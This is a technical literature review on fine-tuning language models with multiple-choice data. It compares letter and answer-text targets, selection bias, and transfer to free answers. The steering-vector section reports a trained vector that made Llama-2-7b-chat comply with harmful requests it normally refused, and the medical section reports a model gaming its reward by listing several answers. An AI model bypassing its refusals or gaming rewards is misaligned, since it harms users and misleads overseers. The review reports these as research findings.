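The most obvious risk is that a hard distractor is correct. Guo and colleagues checked 35,000 rounds of generation on 5,000 medical questions and found 652 candidates that meant the same as the key, such as "Thiamine" for "Vitamin B1". These affected 222 questions, or 4.4%. The procedure discards such candidates, but the checking model is instructed to flag only those with exactly the same meaning. A correct answer more specific than the key would pass, so the generator probably writes correct answers for more than 4.4% of questions.

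Selecting distractors for strength makes this worse. Suppose 2% of candidate distractors are actually correct, and the model picks half of those but only 10% of the false ones. About 9% of the candidates it picks are then correct. The more accurate the model is on the subject, the more often its "mistakes" on these items will be right answers, which a supervised loss would train it to stop giving. A useful check would test whether a distractor correctly answers the question, not whether it is a synonym of the key.

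The other risk is that training on falsehoods makes the model more likely to state them. Hamdan and Yuret observed this in the copy that they trained on wrong answers. On held-out test questions, plausible wrong answers became much more likely and correct ones less likely. They intend this effect, because their method subtracts that copy's scores, but it would be harmful in a single model. This supports the worry about SFT on false rejected answers before DPO.

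Preference losses carry less of this risk because they lower the probability of the distractor relative to the correct answer. Distractors in the prompt also don't create this risk if the loss covers only the answer. If the loss covers the whole text, the model also learns to produce the distractors, and it is most likely to repeat the plausible ones.

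## Experiments on training with the answer letter or the full answer text

Training on multiple-choice questions requires choosing which wrong answers to use and which words the loss covers. The same question can train a model to output "B", "Canberra" or both.

### What each target can teach

If the trainer shuffles the options across many items, each letter is correct about a quarter of the time. Cross-entropy raises the score of "B" on the items where it is correct and lowers it on the rest. If the model outputs each letter a quarter of the time, these changes to a letter's score average to zero. The model can still learn to work out which option is right and find its label, so a letter target mostly rewards reading and matching. Letter training may also strengthen the link between Australia and Canberra, because knowing the fact lowers the loss, but the model only has to recognize "Canberra"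 in the prompt.

Training on the answer text also teaches the model to write the answer. If the prompt leaves out the options, the model can reduce the loss only by making the answer more likely given the question alone. If the prompt lists them, the model can pick an option and copy it, which is closer to the letter task. It then learns to write the right words, but after a list that most users won't supply.

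### Selection bias in Llama 2

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, compared four training targets on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

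To measure selection bias, they moved every correct answer in the test set to A, then to B, and so on. A model that chose by content would score the same each time. After training on letters, the 7B model scored 54.6% on MMLU in the original order, 65.7% with every correct answer at A and 45.6% with every correct answer at B. The bias measure is the average size of these changes:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{bias}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_i-\mathrm{Acc}_0\right|$$

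where $K$ is the number of options, $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ the original accuracy and $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ the accuracy with all correct answers at label $i$. For the 7B model the changes were 11.1, 9.0, 3.8 and 6.8 points, which average to 7.7.

A high value could have two causes. As *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a model may favour a label because that token is common in text, or it may favour a place in the list, such as the end. Moving an answer to D changes both its label and its place, so this test can't separate the two causes.

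### The four targets and their losses

The first two targets use the same loss, $L(y)=-s(x,y)$, where $s$ is T-Few's average log-probability per token. For the letter target, $y$ is just the letter, such as "B". For the second, $y$ is the letter and its answer text, such as "B: Canberra". Averaging over the longer target reduces the letter's weight in the loss. If "B: Canberra" takes four tokens and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the letter contributes 0.301 to the loss instead of 1.204. The letter also comes first, so the model has to choose an option before it generates any answer text, and the remaining tokens mostly train it to copy the text beside that letter.

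The third target restores some of the letter's weight:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSCB}}=L(y)+\beta\,(1-p_s)^{\alpha}\,(-\log p_s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of the correct letter, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The extra term is 0.059 at $p_s=0.30$ and about 0.0001 at $p_s=0.90$, so it has almost no effect on items the model already gets right.

The fourth target, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), adds negative examples that join the text of a wrong option to a random label. For the Australian item, these include "B: Sydney" and "D: Melbourne", but also "A: Sydney", which is a wrong answer with its proper label. Xue and colleagues drew one negative per item and gave it the loss

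$$L_{\mathrm{neg}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}_t\mid x,y^{-}_{<t})-\log\lambda\right)$$

They chose $\lambda$ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. The loss stops pushing once the negative's average probability per token (a geometric mean) falls below $\lambda$. This limit should reduce the squeezing effect, because training does not keep lowering an answer that is already unlikely. (The paper's separate formula for the negatives has the opposite sign, but its combined loss and its description match the version here.)

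| Training target, tested on MMLU | 7B: bias | Accuracy | Lowest accuracy after moving | 13B: bias | Accuracy | Lowest accuracy after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 7.7 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 3.8 | 59.2% | 54.8% |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 53.8% | 47.7% | 5.6 | 58.6% | 50.2% |
| Letter and text, letter reweighted | 3.0 | 54.4% | 49.0% | 3.1 | 58.7% | 54.3% |
| The same with negatives (PIF) | 2.7 | 55.0% | 49.5% | 3.0 | 60.0% | 56.8% |

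Adding the answer text alone reduced bias in the 7B model, increased it in the 13B model and slightly lowered the accuracy of both. PIF had the lowest bias and the highest accuracy, but it gained only 0.4 and 0.8 points of accuracy over letters alone. On CommonsenseQA it gained 0.7 points for the 13B model and lost 0.4 for the 7B model.

PIF also got an extra round of training, because it started from the weights that training on the third target had produced. When Xue and colleagues started it from the original Llama 2 weights instead, the 7B model had a bias of 7.9 and an accuracy of 52.8%, both worse than with plain letter training. The 13B model had a bias of 3.6 and an accuracy of 58.7%, about the same as with letter training. Some of PIF's advantage may therefore come from the extra round, which the letter-trained models did not get.

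Adding a shuffled copy of each training item is simpler than PIF and reduced the 7B model's bias to the same level, 2.7, with an accuracy of 54.3%. DPO was less effective, with a bias of 5.0 for the 7B model and 4.9 for the 13B model. Shuffling the options is the obvious first step for anyone who wants to train on answer letters.

None of these figures measure whether training on targets that include the answer text made a model more likely to write "Canberra" when asked the question without answer choices. Xue and colleagues had every model output only a letter at test time, including the models trained to write the answer as well.

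### Explanations for the bias

Xue and colleagues attribute the bias to weak symbol binding, a poor connection between each label and its content. They measure binding by showing a question in every possible order, 24 for four options, and calculating how often the model picks its most frequent answer. In their example, the model has to judge whether braking to avoid a ball and teaching children the xylophone are morally wrong. It chose "Wrong, Not wrong" in 11 of the 24 orders, for a score of 0.458. The score measures only consistency, so it doesn't reflect that the model never chose "Not wrong, Not wrong", which is surely the right answer.

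In 11 of 12 comparisons between the first two targets, bias and consistency moved in opposite directions. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model that changes its answer when the options move will do badly on both measures almost by definition, whatever the cause. The two measures also don't always move in opposite directions. Reweighting the letter lowered the 7B model's bias from 4.7 to 3.0, but its consistency also fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79.8%.

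The training data may also contribute to the bias. Xue and colleagues found much less bias when they trained on every ordering of a small subset of items, and they noted that CommonsenseQA has more evenly distributed keys than MMLU and less bias. But the models didn't simply copy the key frequencies. The 7B model was most biased towards A, even though A was the rarest key in the MMLU training set, at 22.2%. CommonsenseQA was also easier for both models, with accuracies around 80%, which may help explain the lower bias, since a letter preference has less effect when a model can identify the correct answer.

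*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports more encouraging results for ordinary fine-tuning. Before training on questions from the American bar exam, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 favoured C and D. These preferences shrank with more training samples, and Llama 2 was close to balanced after around 75 to 125. The study counted how often a model chose each letter, but a model can choose all four equally often and still change its answers when the options are reordered.

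Training can reduce selection bias without an answer key. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) trains LoRA weights directly on a measure of how much a model's choices depend on the order of the options. This can make the model's choices more reliable without teaching it which answers are right.

### Letter and text answers in Omni-Thinker

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, tested whether the choice of target matters outside the letter format. They used reinforcement learning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about supervised losses. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason through a question and then answer it, one with a letter and the other with the full answer text. Their training set for general questions had 5,500 items, each with a correct answer and 15 wrong ones written by a language model. The model being trained wrote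 16 responses per question, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The text-trained model's answer had to match the correct string exactly.

The model trained on the full answer text scored 51% on MMLU-Pro with what Li and colleagues call free-form prompts, while the model trained on the answer letter scored 41%. The letter-trained model did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice prompts. The untrained model scored 41.5% on MMLU-Pro in the paper's main results, so training on the letter seems not to have improved performance on the free-form prompts.

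These free-form prompts may still have listed the options. The text-trained model saw the candidate answers during training, as a list without letters. The test prompts probably listed them too, because an exact-match score of 51% would be surprising for a model of this size if it had to guess the wording. If so, the experiment compares two ways of reporting a choice, and the gap is weak evidence about how well the models recall a fact without seeing the options.

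Li and colleagues think that training on full-text answers encourages deeper reasoning, while training on letters risks shallow pattern matching. Another possible explanation is that the letter-trained model sometimes reasoned correctly but then ended with a letter such as "B", as it had been trained to, and exact matching marked it wrong.

Their supervised baseline shows that text answers can help without reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 responses with reasoning per training question from the original model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them, along with similar data for mathematics, coding and writing. This raised the MMLU-Pro score from 41.5% to 47.8%. But they did not train a matching baseline on letters.

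### A supervised comparison

*Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) comes closest to a supervised version of this experiment. Sood and Savelka used LoRA to train four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. One copy of each model saw the options and learned to output the correct letter. Another, trained with the same settings, saw no options and learned to write the text of the correct answer. Sood and Savelka then compared the length-adjusted log-probabilities of the option texts under both copies.

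| Benchmark and model size | Letter-trained, choosing a letter | Letter-trained, comparing texts | Text-trained, comparing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 0.6B | 64.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 92.5% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| SciQ, 0.6B | 88.5% | 75.6% | 86.0% |
| SciQ, 8B | 96.9% | 92.2% | 95.8% |
| HellaSwag, 0.6B | 78.5% | 47.9% | 53.0% |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 95.5% | 74.8% | 80.2% |

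When the test compared answer texts, the text-trained copy scored higher than the letter-trained copy in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.8 to 12.6 points and by 5.3 on average. This is good evidence that supervised training on the answer text does more than training on the letter to make the correct text more likely relative to the wrong ones. Sood and Savelka did not evaluate open-ended generation.

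On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, the smallest model picked the right letter 27.6% of the time before training, barely above chance. After letter training on only 1,119 questions, it scored 64.0% on different questions. That is too few questions to teach it much of the science in the test, so it must mostly have learned to use the multiple-choice format. The 8B model could already use the format, and letter training raised its score only from 90.0% to 92.5%.

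Sood and Savelka conclude from the text-trained models' lower scores that contrasting the correct answer with the wrong ones is more valuable than extra training on the correct answer. The comparison with letter-trained models is weak evidence for this, because a model sees the options when it chooses a letter but not when it scores the answer texts. Lee and colleagues found that untrained models averaged 77.8% on ARC-Challenge when choosing letters and 41.5% when scoring texts, so a large gap exists before any training.

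A third method better supports the claim. Sood and Savelka replaced the model's output layer with one that scores one candidate answer to a question at a time. They trained it with a softmax over the candidates' scores, much like T-Few's length-normalized loss but with a learned score in place of the log-probability. As in text training, the options never appear together in the model's input. The 8B model reached 91.1% on ARC-Challenge, 22 points above the text-trained copy, so training against the distractors probably helps.

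But this learned preference had little effect on the probabilities the model assigned to text. On HellaSwag, the 1.7B model scored 90.8% with the new layer. When Sood and Savelka restored the original output layer and compared text probabilities, it scored 59.2%, while the text-trained copy scored 66.8%. Training a model to state preferred facts therefore requires a loss on the probabilities of the words.

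### An argument against letter signals from steering vectors

A related argument concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without changing its weights. One method, contrastive activation addition, appends "A" to a multiple-choice question in one copy of the prompt and "B" in the other, then averages the difference in activations at the letter over many questions. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that the letter poorly represents the behaviour it labels.

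In one of their examples, the model must choose whether to keep some buried gold without telling the authorities. They appended "(A)", the option to keep it, and applied a vector meant to make the model seek wealth. The model then wrote text advising against keeping the gold. So the activations at "A" may not represent a disposition to do what option A describes.

Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization, trains the vector on pairs of complete responses to a question, with no answer options in the prompt. It uses a loss like DPO's, so that adding the vector makes the target response more likely relative to its opposite, and subtracting it does the reverse. On harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused, this vector made the model comply 73% of the time, while the letter-based vector had no effect.

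This result doesn't isolate the effect of using letters or full text, because the new method also optimizes the vector instead of averaging activations. Cao and colleagues also tested an averaging method with full-text pairs, and it scored 0% too, so full responses alone were evidently not enough. The letter in the gold example also conflicts with a chat model's safety training, which "B" for Canberra would not. The argument from Cao and colleagues is still a good reason to check what a letter-trained model writes when it has to continue past the letter.

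### Length and wording in text targets

A letter is one token with one correct form, whereas the text of an answer can be long and has many acceptable versions. Length affects how much weight the loss gives to the token that determines the answer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the choice between cities happens at one token, "Can". If the loss is averaged over the sentence's seven tokens, that token gets a seventh of the weight. If the loss is summed, the token keeps its full weight, but an item with a twenty-token correct answer contributes twenty terms to the loss, while an item with a one-token answer contributes one.

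Length also affects comparisons between answers. Summing log-probabilities favours short answers, and the usual remedy of dividing by length can favour padding. In the earlier example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.38 over two tokens, or an average log-probability of −0.48 per token. Suppose a distractor is "Sydney, New South Wales", with a probability of 0.45 for "Sydney" and 0.95 for each of the four tokens that follow. Its total probability is 0.37, slightly below Canberra's, but its average log-probability is −0.20 per token, so it scores higher after normalization. The predictable tokens at the end raise the average without making the answer better. Trainers can avoid most of this problem by writing the options in the same form and at similar lengths. Common names also have an advantage over rare ones, which testers can correct for separately.

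The second problem with a text target is that it treats other correct wordings as mistakes. Suppose a model starts its answer with "It" 20% of the time and goes on to write "It's Canberra". Cross-entropy on "Canberra" alone pushes "It" down as hard as it would push down a wrong city with the same probability. Training on thousands of one-word answers may therefore teach the model to answer in one word.

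Varying the target wording is the natural remedy, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tested this with the T5 model, using questions for which annotators had supplied several answers. Training on a randomly chosen answer instead of always using the first one did not affect accuracy. The experiment did not test whether varied wording would keep a model's style more natural.

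Comparing meanings makes scoring more flexible. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replace the option letters with identical dashes and ask the model to write out its chosen answer. They then match the response to the nearest option using a small embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Across five benchmarks and 13 models, this cut the variance in accuracy between positions of the correct answer by about two thirds, with only a small loss of average accuracy. Since the method always picks the nearest option, a response that matches none of them can still count as correct.

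Nowak and colleagues also tested the format on questions made of random words, where a model can only guess. When the options had letters and the prompt included five solved examples with the correct answer moved to the same position as in the test question, some models scored above 95% by picking up the pattern. When dashes replaced the letters and the models answered in full text, several fell close to the 25% expected by chance, but others stayed near 50%. Removing the letters therefore weakens the position cue but does not eliminate it. A trainer could use the same unlabelled lists with the full answer text as the target. This would also fix the wording of the answer, though the model could still copy from the list.

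Leaving the options out of the prompt doesn't suit "Which of the following…" questions or correct answers such as "None of the above". A trainer can rewrite these items, drop them, or keep the options in the prompt.

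## Experiments that train on multiple choice and test on free answers

The comparisons of letter and text targets mostly scored models on listed options, and even Omni-Thinker's "free-form" prompts may have included the options. Other experiments train a model on multiple choice and then have it answer in its own words. Nearly all of them test on new questions, so a model trained on the capital of Australia might have to name the capital of Brazil. These experiments show whether multiple-choice training improves free answers in general, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model will state the particular facts it was trained on.

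*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi et al., 2020) gave an early reason to expect some transfer between formats. Khashabi and colleagues trained a single model on questions in four formats: finding the answer in a passage, writing an answer, multiple choice, and yes or no. It performed about as well as eight models that each specialized in one dataset, and they argued that the boundaries between formats are artificial. For multiple-choice questions, the model wrote out the text of the chosen option instead of its letter. But every format in the tests also appeared in training, so the main result shows that one model can handle all four formats. It doesn't show that training on one format improves performance on another.

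### Supervised multiple-choice training with little transfer

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They took exam questions from six benchmarks and had language models rewrite each one as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and an open question without options. Each format had three wordings. They kept only the 11,842 questions that still make sense without the options. They split the questions into training and test sets before rewriting them, so no version of a test question appeared in training.

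They then used SFT to train all the weights of GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for one pass through the data. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. Three language models graded the fill-in and open answers by majority vote, and their grades matched human grades on about 95% of a sample of 200 responses.

| Training of GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question |
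|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice, plus the other formats for a random 30% of questions | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| All four formats for every question | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.5 points but did not improve answers to open questions, and fill-in accuracy fell by 2.2 points. This is good evidence that training can raise a model's multiple-choice score without improving its free answers.

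The null result on open questions doesn't rule out transfer of the trained facts themselves. The model might have become more likely to answer open versions of the training questions correctly, but the test included none. The training was also light, with one pass at a low learning rate, so the null result is less surprising than it would be after long training.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model on option letters for a different purpose. The data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, and the aim was to make the model's probabilities match the respondents' answers. For example, 53.8% of respondents called more spending on education a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% chose a lower priority, and 3.9% thought it should not be done. The supervised loss on each question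 is

$$-\sum_{v} P(v\mid x)\log Q(v\mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of respondents who chose option $v$, and $Q$ is the probability that the model gives to its letter. An exam item is the special case in which the key has a share of 1, which turns the formula into cross-entropy on the correct letter.

Llama-3.2 1B Instruct learned the task well. Jo measured the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to make them match. After training, the average distance was 0.13 on held-out survey questions, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model across the dataset.

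But the model got worse at MMLU. Jo plotted 15 randomly chosen subjects, and accuracy fell in almost all of them, while the model's probabilities became more evenly spread over the letters. Some of this spreading is expected from the training. Even a perfect model has a loss of 1.03 on the education question, because it must divide its probability among the four letters, whereas its loss on an exam item would be zero. Flattening the probabilities evenly wouldn't change which letter is most likely, so the drop in accuracy means that the training also changed how the model ranks some of the letters.

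Jo describes this as a decline in general knowledge, but also suggests that training on letters may have confused the model about them. To compare free answers, Jo gave the trained and untrained models eight prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about the capital of France, and generated 100 responses to each. The two models' responses showed no discernible difference. This fits the explanation that the model lost some ability to use letters but kept its knowledge, although one easy question about a capital is a very small test of knowledge.

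Two of the eight prompts asked about the death penalty and universal healthcare, topics typical of opinion surveys. The trained model's responses to them didn't visibly change either, so there is no sign that opinions learned by choosing answer letters carried over to free answers. But the check relied on reading the responses for general trends, so it could easily have missed a modest shift in how often the model supported each side.

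In a parallel experiment, Jo trained the same model on the text of short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." This training did change the model's free answers. The untrained model failed to produce any matching answer in 100 attempts for about 30% of the questions, while the trained model failed for 20% of the test questions. MMLU accuracy also rose. But the model learned to stop early. It cut off about a third of its short stories and regularly told jokes without the punchline.

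The survey and game-show questions differ in subject as well as format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. Still, the side effects are what one would expect from each target. The model trained on letters became less accurate at choosing letters, and the model trained on text changed how it writes.

### Adding other formats to the training data

Liu and colleagues' experiments with mixed training sets show that a modest number of open questions can make up for what multiple-choice training lacks. The model trained with 30% of the questions in all formats scored 4.1 points higher on open questions than the model trained on multiple choice alone. The two training sets had the same number of examples, and only about 16% of those in the mixed set were open questions. However, the multiple-choice set reached that size by repeating examples, so its text was less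 varied.

A plausible explanation for the gain is that the model learned how to answer open questions, for instance by committing to one specific answer. New facts are unlikely to be the main cause, because the test questions differed from the training questions. Sood and Savelka's smallest model seems to have improved similarly, by learning to use letters. Better answering helps a model state facts it already knows, but does little for facts it has never learned.

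Liu and colleagues' main measure is cross-format robustness, the share of questions a model solves in all four formats divided by the share it solves in at least one. Before training, GLM4-9B solved 12.1% in all four and 76.7% in at least one, so its robustness was 15.8%. Full multi-format training raised robustness to 21.3%, while multiple-choice training lowered it to 14.8%.

The denominator of that ratio includes many lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random on every wording would solve half of the true-or-false questions and about 16% of four-option questions, so it would solve about 58% of questions in at least one format. The share solved in all four formats is more informative, because guessing rarely produces a correct open answer.

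The finding also holds for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 6.7% of questions in all four formats before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training, and 13.4% after training on all formats. The 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 solved 26.0% before any of this training, more than the 9-billion-parameter version solved after it. Multi-format training raised the larger model's figure to 31.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tried expanding the training questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. When they expanded 30% of the questions this way, GLM4-9B solved 17.8% of questions in all four formats, compared with 17.0% under random selection. For Llama, random selection did better, at 13.0% compared with 11.9%. Picking questions at random is therefore probably good enough when only some can be expanded. Even expanding a random 10% raised GLM4-9B's share from 12.1%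 to 16.2%.

The benefits were much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, an existing collection of difficult tasks that Liu and colleagues did not rewrite. On its open questions, GLM4-9B scored 23.4% before training, 22.3% after multiple-choice training and 24.6% after training on all formats. These differences are in the same direction as the main results but are small enough that they could be due to chance. Multiple-choice training again gave the best multiple-choice score, at 56.0%.

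### Medical models that did transfer

Results from medicine look quite different. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical exam questions in three formats: multiple choice, a short written answer, and a ranked list of possible answers. For SFT, a larger model wrote reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the smaller model on each format, using only responses with the correct answer. For reinforcement learning, the smaller model wrote its own responses and was rewarded for correct ones.

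The researchers tested every model in all three formats on four medical benchmarks. They used language models to rewrite suitable multiple-choice questions as open ones and to check whether written answers meant the same as the answer key. The model trained with SFT on multiple choice scored 48.0% on short answers when only the meaning had to match the key, but 11.1% when the wording had to match.

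| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Multiple choice | Short answer | Correct answer anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| SFT on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| SFT on short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| SFT on ranked lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
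| Reinforcement learning on ranked lists, with a language model as judge | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |

With SFT, multiple-choice training raised short-answer accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than training on short answers did. Among the supervised formats, it also produced lists that most often contained the correct answer, but this is less impressive because the lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats. A fairer measure gives full credit if the correct answer comes first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. On this measure, the model trained on multiple choice scored 39.7%, the model trained on lists 41.9%, and the untrained model 33.1%.

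Part of the gain on multiple choice also comes from following instructions better. The untrained model scored 13.4%, but it scored 31.2% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

The difference from Liu and colleagues' result is most likely due to the reasoning in the training targets. Liu and colleagues' corpus consists of rewritten questions and their answers. In the medical experiment, the SFT loss also covered a stronger model's long explanation about symptoms, diseases and treatments. Only the last line of each target is a multiple-choice answer, so most of the tokens train the model to write medical text that leads to a correct answer, which it also has to do on an open question. Neither experiment compared targets with and without reasoning, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

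Other researchers' models that also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show that this transfer is unreliable. The medical model m1, trained through SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, scored 39.3% on multiple choice, almost the same as Taveekitworachai and colleagues' model. But it scored 39.0% on short answers, lower than the starting model's 43.2%. AlphaMed, trained with reinforcement learning on multiple choice, scored 40.5% on multiple choice and only 9.5% on short answers.

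Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained their own model with reinforcement learning on the same multiple-choice dataset as AlphaMed, and it scored 46.3% on short answers. AlphaMed was trained for about twice as many steps and without a reward for response format. But doubling the length of their own training or removing the format reward made little difference, so the cause of AlphaMed's poor result remains unclear.

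When Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave AlphaMed further reinforcement learning on short answers, its score in that format rose from 9.5% to 38.4%. The training may have taught it some medicine, but a 29-point gain suggests that the model had not simply lost its knowledge and mostly needed to relearn how to give a short answer.

The format of the training data can hurt in other ways. The model trained with SFT on ranked lists kept producing lists when the prompt asked for something else, which explains its 1.2% on short answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning on short answers learned to exploit its reward, which only required the correct phrase to appear somewhere in the answer. It often gave several answers at once, and the stricter grader at test time marked these wrong. A supervised loss on a fixed answer doesn't reward the model for adding alternatives to the target.

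The medical study also shows a weakness in grading free answers against a single key. Taveekitworachai and colleagues regraded one model's answer lists on 1,149 MedQA questions for which medical experts had marked all the valid answers. On 43 questions, the original key had counted the list as wrong even though the list contained another valid answer. Those lists should count as correct if the goal of training is true answers, but not if the only goal is to make the model state the preferred answer.

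### Guessing and reasoning style in reinforcement learning

In one case, multiple-choice training led to better free answers than free-form training did. In *Asking like Socrates*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. In the final stage, they compared reinforcement learning on ordinary questions with reinforcement learning on a multiple-choice version of the same data. They tested both models on RSVQA, a benchmark of short free-form answers, with five attempts per question.

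| Final training stage | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 72.0% | 90.6% |
| Free-form questions | 74.7% | 76.9% | 90.9% |
| Multiple choice | 75.2% | 78.3% | 92.5% |

The two formats differed by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, but training was noticeably steadier with multiple choice. With free-form questions, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated.

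However, this multiple-choice format is unusual. Each item pairs one image with 11 to 14 questions and proposed answers, such as "Are there cars in the image? no", and the model must judge which answers are correct. Several can be correct, and the model earns a share of the reward for every option it judges correctly. One item therefore tests about a dozen facts instead of the single fact tested by an ordinary question. The extra information in each reward could explain the steadier training just as well as the presence of options.

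The free answers in this field are also mostly "yes", "no" or a number. A model that can judge whether "3" is the right number of ships needs to learn little more to answer "3" itself. The gap between recognizing and producing a correct answer should be larger for names, explanations and medical diagnoses.

Shao and colleagues turned free-form questions into multiple choice to prevent the model from earning rewards by guessing, since a random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, instead turned multiple-choice questions about finance into open ones before reinforcement learning, because a model can guess an option without understanding the question. The two decisions are consistent, since both make a lucky guess less likely to earn the full reward. Neither is a reason to prefer one format in supervised training, where the model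 isn't rewarded for guessing.

Pang and colleagues' conversion is still useful for supervised training because it can turn the options of one multiple-choice item into several open questions, so the item can supply more facts than its correct answer alone. *FEVO* doesn't isolate how much the change of format helped.

The training format can also change how a model reasons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on mathematics problems. One version of the data kept the original free-form problems, and the other added four wrong answers written by GPT-4o to make five-option questions. Both versions covered the same subject and used the same reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

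They then had GPT-4o classify the models' responses along six dimensions, such as whether the reasoning works from details to a conclusion or the other way round. They measured the differences with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Changing the format produced differences of up to 1.5. Changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge, while keeping the multiple-choice format, always produced differences below 0.2.

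The difference also appeared on the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard. The model trained on multiple choice wrote shorter, more structured answers and tended to consider several approaches early on. The model trained on free-form problems usually followed one approach and kept checking it, using the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the other model. Habits from multiple choice can therefore carry over to free answers, but the study doesn't compare how often the two models were right, so the shorter answers with less checking could be either more efficient or more careless.

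Lee and colleagues also averaged the two models' weights in different proportions, and the reasoning style mostly shifted gradually from one model's to the other's. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of responses that reasoned from details upwards fell from nearly 85% to about 15% as the mix moved from the multiple-choice model to the free-form one. This is a way to adjust the style after training, but it requires training both models first.

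Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may not produce effects this large. In reinforcement learning, the model develops its own strategies for reaching the reward, and having answer options makes some strategies more effective than others. SFT on a bare letter or short answer includes no reasoning, and SFT on someone else's reasoning mostly teaches the model that writer's style.

### From written replies to a multiple-choice inventory

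Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested the reverse direction by asking whether a model that learns something from written text chooses the matching option in a questionnaire. They used beliefs about the self from a psychological theory that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy.

Wu and colleagues wrote six sets of training data, one for each of the beliefs that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Each set had about 343 brief first-person replies reacting to everyday events, such as a late bus, and the replies almost never named the belief. They trained ten models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters on each set, using SFT with LoRA and computing the loss only on the replies.

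Clinicians wrote the test, an inventory of 96 situations with six possible replies to each, one for every belief. Wu and colleagues defined the model's choice as the reply with the highest average log-probability per token, the same score that T-Few uses. They focused on 60 items about matters that the training data didn't cover, such as how a person copes or explains an event. Before training, the model chose each belief's reply on an average of 16.7% of these items. After training on a belief, it chose that belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

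Wu and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. One was that any fine-tuning on such conversations would have a similar effect, so they trained three of the models on neutral replies to the same events. This alone raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, so the results could have been misleading without a control. Every model trained on a belief still chose it more often than its neutral counterpart did. Another explanation was a general shift towards negative or positive replies. If only tone mattered, the trained belief would have made up 33% of the choices with the right tone, but it made up 46% to 52%. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

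The test compared the probabilities of six written replies, and training had raised the probability of similar replies. The models never saw the six replies together or chose a letter, so the change of format was small. This makes the result weaker evidence of transfer from written text to multiple choice than it first appears.

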